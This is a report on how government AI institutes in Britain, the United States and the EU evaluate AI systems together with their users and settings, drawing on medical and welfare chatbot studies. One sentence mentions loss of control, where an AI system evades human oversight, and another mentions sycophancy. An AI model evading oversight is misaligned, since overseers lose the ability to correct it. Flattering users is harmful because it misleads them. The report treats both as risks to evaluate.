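# Socio-technical evaluation of AI systems by government AI safety and security institutes

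## What socio-technical evaluation is and which government bodies do it

Government AI safety and security institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments have since followed. Much of their testing examines the AI model by itself, by giving it tasks and scoring the results. A socio-technical evaluation assesses the AI system together with the people who use it, the organisations that deploy it and the setting in which it works.

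Medical advice shows why evaluators might want the wider, socio-technical kind of evaluation. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* notes that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, has passed several medical licensing exams. Giving a model an exam is an automated test, meaning a repeatable test that scores the model's answers without people using the system. Automated tests are often benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. Exam questions are complete because the examiner has already picked out the symptoms that matter and written them down.

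People's health questions to chatbots are often very different from exam questions. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, filtered two large public collections of chatbot logs down to 11,000 English-language conversations about health. Users often asked for a diagnosis or treatment first and gave the medical history later. One asked how to lower a laboratory value and only afterwards mentioned that a clinician had said it was genetic and not something to act on. About 23% of the messages asking about treatment were leading questions, such as "will this drug work for my condition?" Two clinicians each reviewed 75 of these and agreed that 18 asked about an inappropriate treatment. Such questions invite sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user already believes. The analysis did not assess the quality of the replies, and some of the users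 may have been students or researchers.

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised controlled trial of what people do with the answer a system gives them. Such a trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so that evaluators can attribute differences in outcome to the condition. In March 2024, 600 people in Germany without professional medical training each read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among those who saw Ada's advice. It barely changed among those who saw ChatGPT's, going from 54.8% to 54.2%.

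The models' scores alone would suggest otherwise. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a systematic review, reports that language models get 58% to 76% of such decisions right and lay people 47% to 62%, so advice from the models ought to help. But five in six of the people who saw ChatGPT's answer kept their first choice, and of the 50 who changed, 39 moved towards more urgent care. In cases where self-care was the right answer, the share of correct choices fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used the tools. One had felt sure that a case was not urgent but was confused after seeing ChatGPT list the worst diagnoses first.

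Even with Ada, which was a success, only 63 of the 170 people who began with a wrong choice and then saw correct advice from the app switched to the right one. The app itself had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%).

The trial has limits. Participants read a stored answer instead of conversing with the system, the symptoms were not their own, and no group went without advice (each person's first choice served as the comparison). The trial also used the ChatGPT of early 2024, which is several generations old. The results therefore provide little evidence of how much a patient gains from a chatbot today. They do show that a tool's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of a person using it, so an evaluator who wants to know the second has to measure it.

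In evaluation, a construct is the quality a test is meant to measure, such as reliability, persuasiveness or, here, usefulness to patients. Evaluators can't observe a construct directly, so they measure indicators of it, such as the share of people who pick the right level of care. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from the measurement, so it depends on the conclusion as well as the test. For example, GPT-4's exam results are good evidence that it can answer exam questions but weak evidence that it helps patients.

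### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

The clearest framework for this wider kind of evaluation comes from a developer, Google DeepMind. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) starts from safety engineering. Engineers in industries with hazardous materials used to assess how each component or step might fail, and they treated the sum of those assessments as the safety of the whole. That worked in constrained settings, but it works poorly where people and software interact freely, because their interactions can cause accidents even when every part does what its designers intended. Weidinger and colleagues argued that AI evaluation also needed to move from components to systems, and they proposed three layers of evaluation, each adding more context than the one before.

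The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including training data and the filters that block unwanted output. The human-interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, and the systemic layer covers how its widespread use affects society. The framework's example is misinformation. At the capability layer, an evaluator asks whether the system tends to produce false statements. At the human-interaction layer, the evaluator asks whether those statements deceive anyone, which depends on who is using the system, in what context, and whether the application clearly labels synthetic content. At the systemic layer, the concern is public knowledge and trust in shared media, which depend on a society's norms for sharing information and whether it has institutions that check facts. The same model, with the same error rate, could therefore do quite different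 amounts of harm in two countries.

The medical case divides in the same way. The licensing exam tests capability, and the German trial tests human interaction, though in a somewhat limited way because participants didn't type anything. Kopka and colleagues also raise the systemic concern that if confusing advice sends enough people with minor complaints to hospital, emergency services will have to handle the extra demand. A trial of individual decisions can't measure that effect, but it can give reason to look for it.

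Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the safety evaluations that existed in 2023 and found that they mainly tested capabilities and neglected human interaction and systemic impact. In health, at least, the imbalance persists. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, reports that the evidence on chatbots for assessing symptoms consists mainly of people's own accounts of their views and use. The surveys and experiments it covers rely largely on what people say they intend to do and rarely observe whether they follow the advice or seek care.

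Weidinger and colleagues say that the boundaries between layers are gradual. Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or break its rules, normally tests capability. But if evaluators observe the red teamer as well as the output, and record how much effort the attack took, they also learn about human interaction, because they see how hard it is for a person with bad intentions to misuse the system. Field testing, in which evaluators record what happens when people use a system for ordinary purposes in realistic conditions, belongs more clearly to the human-interaction layer. Society also influences the model, since the people whose judgements developers use to adapt a system bring their own opinions and backgrounds to the work.

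An evaluator can use the layers to decide where to look, but not to decide how much harm is too much. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this by describing every evaluation as ending in a judgement against some standard of "good", "fair" or "safe enough". That standard has to come from outside the measurements.

### Before and after release

Assessments also differ in timing. An ex-ante assessment takes place before a system is released or deployed, when its findings can still change or stop the product. An ex-post assessment takes place after release and looks at how the system is actually used and the effects of that use.

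This distinction is independent of the layers. Weidinger and colleagues say the layers have no chronological order and evaluators can work on all of them at the same time, so automated tests need not come before studies of people. Some of the health studies also don't follow the expected pairing between the two distinctions.

Automated tests can be run after a model's release. For *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), researchers put 50 patient questions to two versions of GPT that the public was already using. They asked each question three times in each of five combinations of version and access mode, for 750 answers in total, and no patient took part. They tested products already in use because the same model can have different instructions, tools and safeguards depending on whether a person reaches it through ordinary ChatGPT, ChatGPT Health or the programming interface that software developers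 use. Results from one of these may not hold for the others. Institutes also test released models. The US institute has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) open for anyone to download.

A trial with people before release needs no special method. Kopka and colleagues tested a public product, but they showed participants answers they had collected beforehand. A developer could collect answers from an unreleased model and run the same trial, but could not observe use by the general public until after release. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations* analysed the logs of 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free symptom-checking website, between January and August 2025. Visitors could choose between a structured questionnaire and a conversation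 with a language model. The logs record who used the site, their complaint, the urgency the tool assigned to it and what they then intended to do. They cover real use on a far larger scale than laboratory studies, but do not show what people did afterwards.

All the combinations are possible, but some are harder than others. Systemic effects are the hardest to assess early, because the system is not yet widely used and an evaluator can only estimate what effects wide use would have.

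"Before release" also means different things to different organisations. A developer builds the system, and a deployer puts it to use, as a hospital does when it adds a chatbot to its website. If the hospital builds its chatbot on a model that has been public for a year, any new test by the developer comes after release, but a test before the chatbot launches is still ex-ante for the hospital. That test may be the first to include the hospital's own patients and instructions.

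### The institutes

In this report, an institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI systems and is usually not a regulator. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the early ones in Britain, the United States and Japan as technical government institutions with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their work centres on evaluations and also includes research, standards and international cooperation.

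The British institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It started as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers of plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had a third name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which appears on its NIST web page. The change follows a White House campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as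 ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). In the centre's recent documents, "SI" therefore means what everyone else calls AI, not a more powerful class of system.

According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

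Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024. That year Singapore gave the role to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, and the European Union launched its AI Office, which does similar evaluation work but also regulates the European market. Canada and South Korea both opened institutes in November 2024. France had an AI Evaluation Center by October 2024 and created a national institute for AI evaluation and security in January 2025. Araujo and colleagues saw France as giving innovation more weight than the early institutes did. India announced an institute in January 2025, and Australia announced one in November 2025. Kenya takes part through the institutes' international network.

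Less of the institutes' work is socio-technical than the range of countries might suggest. Araujo and colleagues describe the early institutes' evaluations as tests of behaviour and capabilities, with cyber, chemical and biological misuse as the typical concerns, and they report a criticism that this specialisation may neglect fairness and bias. The American centre's current list of tasks has a similar emphasis, but adds foreign systems and their adoption. Misuse also depends on people, because a model's knowledge of chemistry is dangerous to the extent that it gives somebody an ability they would otherwise lack. Evaluators use the term "uplift" for how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the other means they have. Measuring uplift directly requires human participants, so even a body with a narrow security remit has reason to work at the human-interaction layer.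 NIST has published a draft of *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

The network that connects the institutes began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government presents the change as a refocusing on the science of measurement in its press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

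The British institute, the American institute and the network have now all dropped "safety" from their names. A name is weak evidence of what an organisation tests, and the network's output since then is a better guide. Its members met again in Seoul in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they discussed the difficulties of evaluating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The network completed its first joint guidance on how to evaluate AI at the same time.

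## Mandate, access and the division of work

Before an AI institute tests anything, it has to know which risks it is responsible for, what it may inspect and who will act on its findings. In the US, a single road safety agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards, as ABC News describes in a comparison with AI testing. By contrast, an AI institute often needs the developer's permission to test a system, and it can usually only advise on what should follow.

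The choices also constrain one another. An institute responsible for assessing chemical weapons risks needs the model, chemists and a secure room. One responsible for assessing how medical chatbots affect patients also needs conversation logs and a hospital that will let it observe the chatbots in use. Without that access, it cannot carry out its wider remit.

### Britain: voluntary access

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Only legislation could change that. The institute has focused on testing models before release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit those tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Some of the cooperation is set out in writing, such as the institute's memorandum of understanding on research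 with Google DeepMind, but a memorandum of this kind normally records intentions and is not enforceable in court.

Ministers have been reluctant to legislate. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the 2026 Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He reasoned that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that this overstated English law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Copyright law also gives evaluators no right to inspect a model.

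The government's position has since moved a little. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, raises the possibility of using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. That bill mainly concerns essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The government was still making requests of AI developers at the end of November. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham asks them to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The same announcement mentions £500 million of new money, shared between testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

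### The United States: testing by agreement

The American centre began with a similar arrangement. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer.

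In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second arrangement, which gives most of the work to security agencies. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities within 60 days. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order provides for consultation with NIST's director but does not mention the centre.

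A participating developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Access is subject to confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure requirements. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

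The White House finalised the framework on 3 August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) describes the framework as a set of tests of hacking ability. The official who announced it gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. The White House also did not say when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House had not published the document. The June order is therefore the best public guide to the terms, though the final version may differ.

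It is debatable how voluntary the arrangement is. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This gives developers a strong reason to volunteer, regardless of what the order says about licensing.

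The Congressional Research Service also sees possible gaps in coverage, since major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which do not depend on money from the developers, while leaving the final decision to the agencies. An extra assessor would slow the process, but the Federation considers the delay manageable because these centres already have the staff and secure facilities.

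For a socio-technical evaluation, the time limit and the secrecy matter more than who applies the threshold. Automated tests fit easily into 30 days. An online trial might fit too, although nondisclosure rules would make it hard for evaluators to let the public use the model. They might have to show people stored answers instead, as the German trial of medical advice did. Watching how hospital staff adapt to a new tool takes much longer, and the hospital doesn't have the tool during those 30 days.

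The centre's standing is also uncertain. Two former officials told the Associated Press that centre officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to alter or mute its findings in deference to the tech industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

Proposals in Congress would replace much of this with law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. All three were still proposals in early December 2026, and most of the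 SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### The European Union: power to demand information

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks, under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Developers of these models have had legal duties since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. All of them must document their models, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

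The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 it can request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model when that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to do this and request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93 it can then request that the developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a developer can be fined for refusing access alone.

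This is the only one of the three arrangements that sets a legal penalty for refusing an evaluator access. It also defines risk most broadly. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so it can cover the effects of ordinary use.

However, the Office does not approve models before release, so a developer can put a model on the European market before the Office has tested it. The British institute may well see a model earlier than the Office does, even though only the Office has legal powers. A legal demand may also produce less than cooperation does, because a company can hand over the legally required documents without providing an engineer to explain them.

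### Who holds the evidence

An evaluator with access to the model can do most of the work at the capability layer. Evidence for the human-interaction and systemic layers is scattered among organisations that have no general duty to pool it. The example in the table is a hospital that adds a chatbot to its website.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it usually misses | Layer it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
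| Developer | The model, its safeguards and usage logs from many customers | What people do after the conversation ends | Capability, and part of human interaction |
| Deployer (the hospital) | How staff and patients use the chatbot, and who turns up for care | How the model was trained and how it behaves elsewhere | Human interaction |
| Sector regulator (for health care) | Complaints and incidents from many hospitals | Harm that nobody notices or reports | Systemic, in part |
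| Institute | Its own test results, across several developers' models | Everyday use, unless somebody shares the records | Capability, and human interaction in experiments |
| Outside evaluator | Public products, and whatever a contract allows | Anything the developer or deployer keeps confidential | Depends on access |

Of these, only the developer can change the model. It also has the most direct record of how people use the model, but it has a commercial interest in what that record shows. An institute with access to the model does not automatically get the usage logs. For example, Executive Order 14409 offers the government access to covered models but doesn't mention usage data. The AI Office could in principle ask for logs if it needed them to assess whether a developer was complying with the Act.

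Even complete logs would lack information that only a deployer has. The Symptomate logs recorded what visitors intended to do about their symptoms, but a hospital can see whether people came in and what was wrong with them. It can also see how staff change the way they work, for example when a nurse starts rewriting the chatbot's summaries because they leave out current medication. The hospital can fix its own instructions and procedures or stop using the tool, but it depends on the developer to fix faults in the model.

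The American framework gives some deployers early access to models, because its trusted partners may include operators of critical infrastructure. Before a model's general release, these operators could in principle report on how it fits into real work. But the order gives them access for cybersecurity purposes and does not direct them to study anything else.

Unlike the British and American institutes, a sector regulator has the power to act on a finding within its own field. Its complaints data can show a pattern across many deployers, but people complain only when they know something went wrong. Someone whom a chatbot sends to hospital unnecessarily may be grateful for the caution and not complain. Near-miss reporting of the kind the British government is considering would catch some failures before they cause harm, provided somebody recognises them as failures.

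Outside evaluators can fill gaps between the others, but their independence depends on who hires them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). These auditors might see more than an institute does, but they would work for the companies they audit. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations had already told Senate leaders in a joint letter that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and called for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

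### From safety to security

An institute could combine this evidence only if its remit covered the harms concerned. The British and American governments have narrowed their institutes' remits. When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but would prioritise serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift to AI security from the focus on AI safety under an order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

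Under their narrower mandates, the institutes still do some research involving people. Uplift studies of misuse remain in scope. The AI Security Institute still describes its task as understanding the "capabilities and impacts" of advanced AI, and it has published large experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. Ministers also want protection against loss of control, where an AI system evades human oversight.

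Most of the excluded harms involve no attacker. A patient may misread a correct answer, or a caseworker may accept a biased recommendation because checking it takes too long. Neither case involves misuse or loss of control. The American framework is narrower still, because it covers models only on the basis of their hacking ability. It would exclude a model that hacked poorly but gave millions of people bad medical advice.

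There are practical reasons for a narrow remit. The British institute has more than a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), but knowing how to test a model for cyber-attacks does not equip someone to study welfare offices. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching these staff, whom they consider the institute's most critical asset. A narrow remit also helps with access, because a developer has less to fear from a confidential test for weapons risks, whose results it also wants, than from an open-ended inquiry into what its product does to society. Finally, a small set of prepared tests can produce results before release, when there may be only weeks available.

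The argument against this is that harms from ordinary use are already happening and may go unexamined. Breese describes British legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing present harm. One of her examples of present harm is a false intelligence report that could have escalated into warfare. The other is damage to mental health, for which she links to research on an association between daily AI use and depressive symptoms. The association does not show whether AI use causes depression or depressed people use AI more, which is a good reason for a public body to investigate.

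One possible answer, from Narayan's speech, is that the rest of government deals with social harms directly. He points to a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and to an announced social media ban for under-16s. But a ban can only address a harm that people have already recognised, and finding a harm such as a chatbot's tendency to confuse patients takes an evaluation.

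A narrow remit is reasonable if another body with enough access examines ordinary use. Sector regulators are the obvious candidates, but they may lack the technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a wider role for the British institute that might help. It could support private assurance firms, which check AI systems for their customers, and help set the requirements those firms must meet for sensitive government work. Several other national institutes already use its open-source testing software, Inspect. The proposal is mainly about security and economic growth, but the same division of work could apply to ordinary use, with the institute developing methods and others applying them in hospitals or benefit offices. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the wider role would need a political decision to expand the institute's mandate.

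### Dependence on developers

Even with a wider remit, an institute would still need developers' consent to access their systems. Critics of voluntary access worry that developers could withdraw it, and also that an institute might soften its findings to keep it.

In September 2026, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their reviews. The institute lost access for 17 days, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take access for granted. On 12 October, the British government confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government.

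The request came from a government, although the episode is often framed as a problem of company goodwill. A British law requiring developers to share their models would help if a company refused for its own reasons. It would help less if the US government told an American company to wait, because the company would then have to choose which government to disobey. Britain could gain some leverage by making access a condition of selling in its market, roughly as the EU does, but it could still end up testing a model after Americans had begun using it.

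There is less evidence for the second worry, as none of the contributions to the British debate discussed here identifies a finding that the institute softened to please a developer. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities, which suggests that developers let it look for real faults, but developers benefit from fixing these. A harder test would be a finding that cost a developer money and had no easy fix. On 30 November the Prime Minister asked the institute to publish a letter that had briefed him on the growing risks of AI. Such a public warning shows some independence, but warning about the technology in general is easier than warning about one company's product the week before its launch.

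Supporters of the current model reply that expertise matters more than legal powers. Narayan compares the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833. He says Parliament's earlier laws to protect children in the mills achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. This is a fair point about the limits of law on its own, but the comparison also supports the case for legal powers, since the inspectors had laws to enforce and no law obliges developers to give the institute access.

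Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead propose making the institute useful in ways that do not depend on early access. They want it to do more research on problems such as verifying claims about AI systems and tracing the actions of AI agents. They also think it could act as an honest broker internationally because it belongs to neither AI superpower. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with both the United States and China, but on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

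Socio-technical work could make institutes less dependent on developers. An institute needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, but it can buy access to a public one and study its use in a hospital that agrees to take part. The institute would still lack the developer's logs, and its findings would come too late to stop the release.

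## Turning a feared harm into a question that can be tested

"The benefits chatbot could hurt people" is a reasonable worry, but it is too vague to test. Evaluators need to specify which people could be hurt, what would happen to them, and how much harm would lead someone to change their plans. They should do this before choosing methods, because these details affect which methods will work.

The benefits chatbot in this section is an invented example. A welfare agency puts it on its website to tell people what they can claim and what to write on the form. People then submit their own claims, and staff check each one before paying it. The agency expects 200,000 consultations a year.

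### From the harm back to the model

The evaluators start by naming the people the chatbot could harm and what would happen to them, because "claimants could get bad advice" is too vague. One woman might lose money because the chatbot wrongly told her that she didn't qualify. Another might leave a cash gift from a relative off her form because the chatbot said she didn't need to report it, then be overpaid and have to repay the money. The second mistake is realistic. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-based chatbots generally answer correctly that such a gift counts as income, but can sometimes say that claimants don't need to report it.

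An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that evaluations should start with a harm and work back to its possible causes. Many evaluations instead start with something worrying that a model can do, then look for ways it might cause harm. Starting with the harm brings in causes outside the model. For example, the woman with the cash gift might have made the same mistake because the form is confusing, which a better chatbot wouldn't fix.

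The next step is to draw the chain of events that connects the model's output to the harm. Here, a person asks a question, the chatbot gives a wrong answer, the person acts on it, staff fail to notice the error, and the agency pays the wrong amount. Only the wrong answer comes from the model. Acting on it is a human step, which may depend on how confident the answer sounds and whether the person has anyone else to ask. Checking the claim is an organisational step, which depends on how much time the agency allows for each claim. Evaluators should mark the human and organisational steps on the chain, because a test of the model alone can't measure them.

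Each step then needs a construct. For the chatbot's answer it is accuracy. For the person it is reliance, or how far people act on what the chatbot tells them, and for the staff it is the ability to detect errors. Multiplying the indicators together gives a rough estimate of the harm:

*people harmed per year = consultations × error rate × share who follow the advice × share of errors staff miss*

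Suppose the chatbot gets 5% of a set of test questions wrong. At that rate, it would give 10,000 wrong answers a year. If 60% of people follow them, 6,000 act on bad advice, and if staff miss half of the resulting errors, the chatbot harms 3,000 people. But people in real conversations leave out facts that a test question would include, so the error rate may be higher. If it is 15%, the same calculation gives 9,000 people harmed.

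| Factor | Value in the example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 200,000 a year | The agency's forecast before launch and its usage logs afterwards |
| Error rate | 5% on test questions, 15% in real conversations | An automated test for the first figure. For the second, benefits experts mark a random sample of conversations from a field test or the logs |
| Share who follow the advice | 60% | An experiment with mock claims, or a follow-up survey of real users |
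| Share of errors staff miss | 50% | Practice claims with known errors in them, or a second check on a random sample of paid claims |

The two human factors are harder to measure than the error rate, but evaluators have measured similar ones. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial with 2,302 people. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice. That is a starting point for the 60%, though people may overstate how much they followed, and taking personal advice is different from filling in a government form.

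Gosciak and colleagues studied a step close to the staff's. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance and other benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions, drawn from a set of 770 that the researchers had based on errors found in official audits. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote these suggestions in advance so that they could set their accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%. The results are therefore less likely to go out of date when models improve, because they show how people respond to a given level of accuracy rather than how accurate a particular model is.

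### Compared with what, and what would change

The evaluators need to compare the estimate of 3,000 harmed people with what would happen without the chatbot, because some of those people would have made a mistake anyway. The agency can't decide whether to launch from the estimate alone. In Los Angeles, the caseworkers who had no chatbot answered only 49% of the questions correctly. The questions were deliberately difficult (guessing would score 20% to 25%), but the result is still a reason not to compare a chatbot with a perfect adviser.

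The right comparison depends on the decision. An agency deciding whether to offer any AI should compare the chatbot with what it provides now, perhaps a phone line and printed guidance. If people would turn to a search engine when they couldn't get through on the phone, the evaluators should test the search engine too. An agency replacing an older chatbot needs to know whether the new one is better.

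Suppose the agency already has an older chatbot that gives wrong answers in 8% of real conversations. If people follow it and staff miss its errors just as often, it harms 4,800 people a year. A new chatbot with a 5% error rate would harm 1,800 fewer people, while one with a 15% error rate would harm 4,200 more. The agency could therefore make the wrong decision if it relied on the test questions. It should also check whether people follow both chatbots equally often, since they may trust the more fluent one more.

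Finally, the agency should decide in advance what result would change its plans. It might commit to launching only if the evidence shows an error rate below 8% in real conversations. Otherwise, it would limit the chatbot to simple questions or add staff checks. Without this commitment, a manager with a launch date to meet can decide afterwards that 9% is close enough.

The threshold also determines how much testing the agency needs. Without one, an evaluator might stop after 100 conversations. If experts find 5 errors in those 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the agency can't tell whether it is above or below the threshold. With 20 errors in 400 conversations, the range narrows to about 3% to 7.6%, and its upper end is just under the threshold.

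### What the formula assumes

It is easy to put the wrong numbers into this formula. The 60% has to be the share of people who follow *wrong* advice, and the 50% has to be the share of errors staff miss *in those people's claims*. If evaluators instead measure how often people follow advice in general, or how often staff miss errors in general, they are assuming that the factors are independent.

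The chatbot's error rate and the rate at which staff miss its errors often won't be independent. A chatbot may make most of its mistakes on difficult questions, where staff are also least able to catch them. Suppose half the consultations are easy and half are hard. The chatbot gets 1% of the easy ones wrong and 9% of the hard ones, and staff miss 20% of errors on easy questions and 80% on hard ones. The average error rate is still 5% and the average miss rate is still 50%, but the number of people harmed rises from 3,000 to 4,440.

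The Los Angeles experiment gives reason to expect this. On hard questions, unaided caseworkers were right only 22% of the time. On easy questions, however, Gosciak and colleagues found that a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds compared with seeing no suggestion. If the welfare agency shows staff the chatbot's answer while they check a claim, they may miss errors they would have noticed on their own.

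The formula also leaves out people whom the staff never see. Suppose that, of the 6,000 people who follow wrong advice in the first calculation, 1,500 don't claim because the chatbot told them they didn't qualify. Staff miss all of these cases because there is no claim to correct. The other 4,500 submit faulty claims, and staff miss a third of them, or 1,500. Staff still miss 3,000 cases in total, or 50%. But an exercise with practice claims would measure only the one-third miss rate, and evaluators who applied it to all 6,000 people would predict 2,000 missed cases.

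The calculation makes other assumptions that affect what the total means. It treats every consultation as a different person, although one claimant may ask the same question several times. It gives a delayed payment the same weight as a lost month's rent. It also assumes that correct answers do no harm, although people may misread or ignore them. Even when every chatbot suggestion was correct, the Los Angeles caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, and their gains levelled off once the chatbot's accuracy passed about 80%. Improving the model beyond that point may therefore help less than the formula implies.

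The number of consultations may not stay at 200,000 either. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a related evaluation that included a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles. Use of the chatbot tended to decline during the pilot.

The estimate rests on so many assumptions that the agency should use it mainly to decide what to measure next. If tripling the error rate would reverse the decision, the agency should spend its money on marking real conversations. If varying staff checks across their plausible range affects the decision more, it should spend the money on testing staff instead.

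### NIST's draft framework

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a government method for designing this kind of evaluation. It came out on 7 August, and the comment period closed on 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification normally means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. "Athlon" alludes to sports with several events, such as the decathlon.

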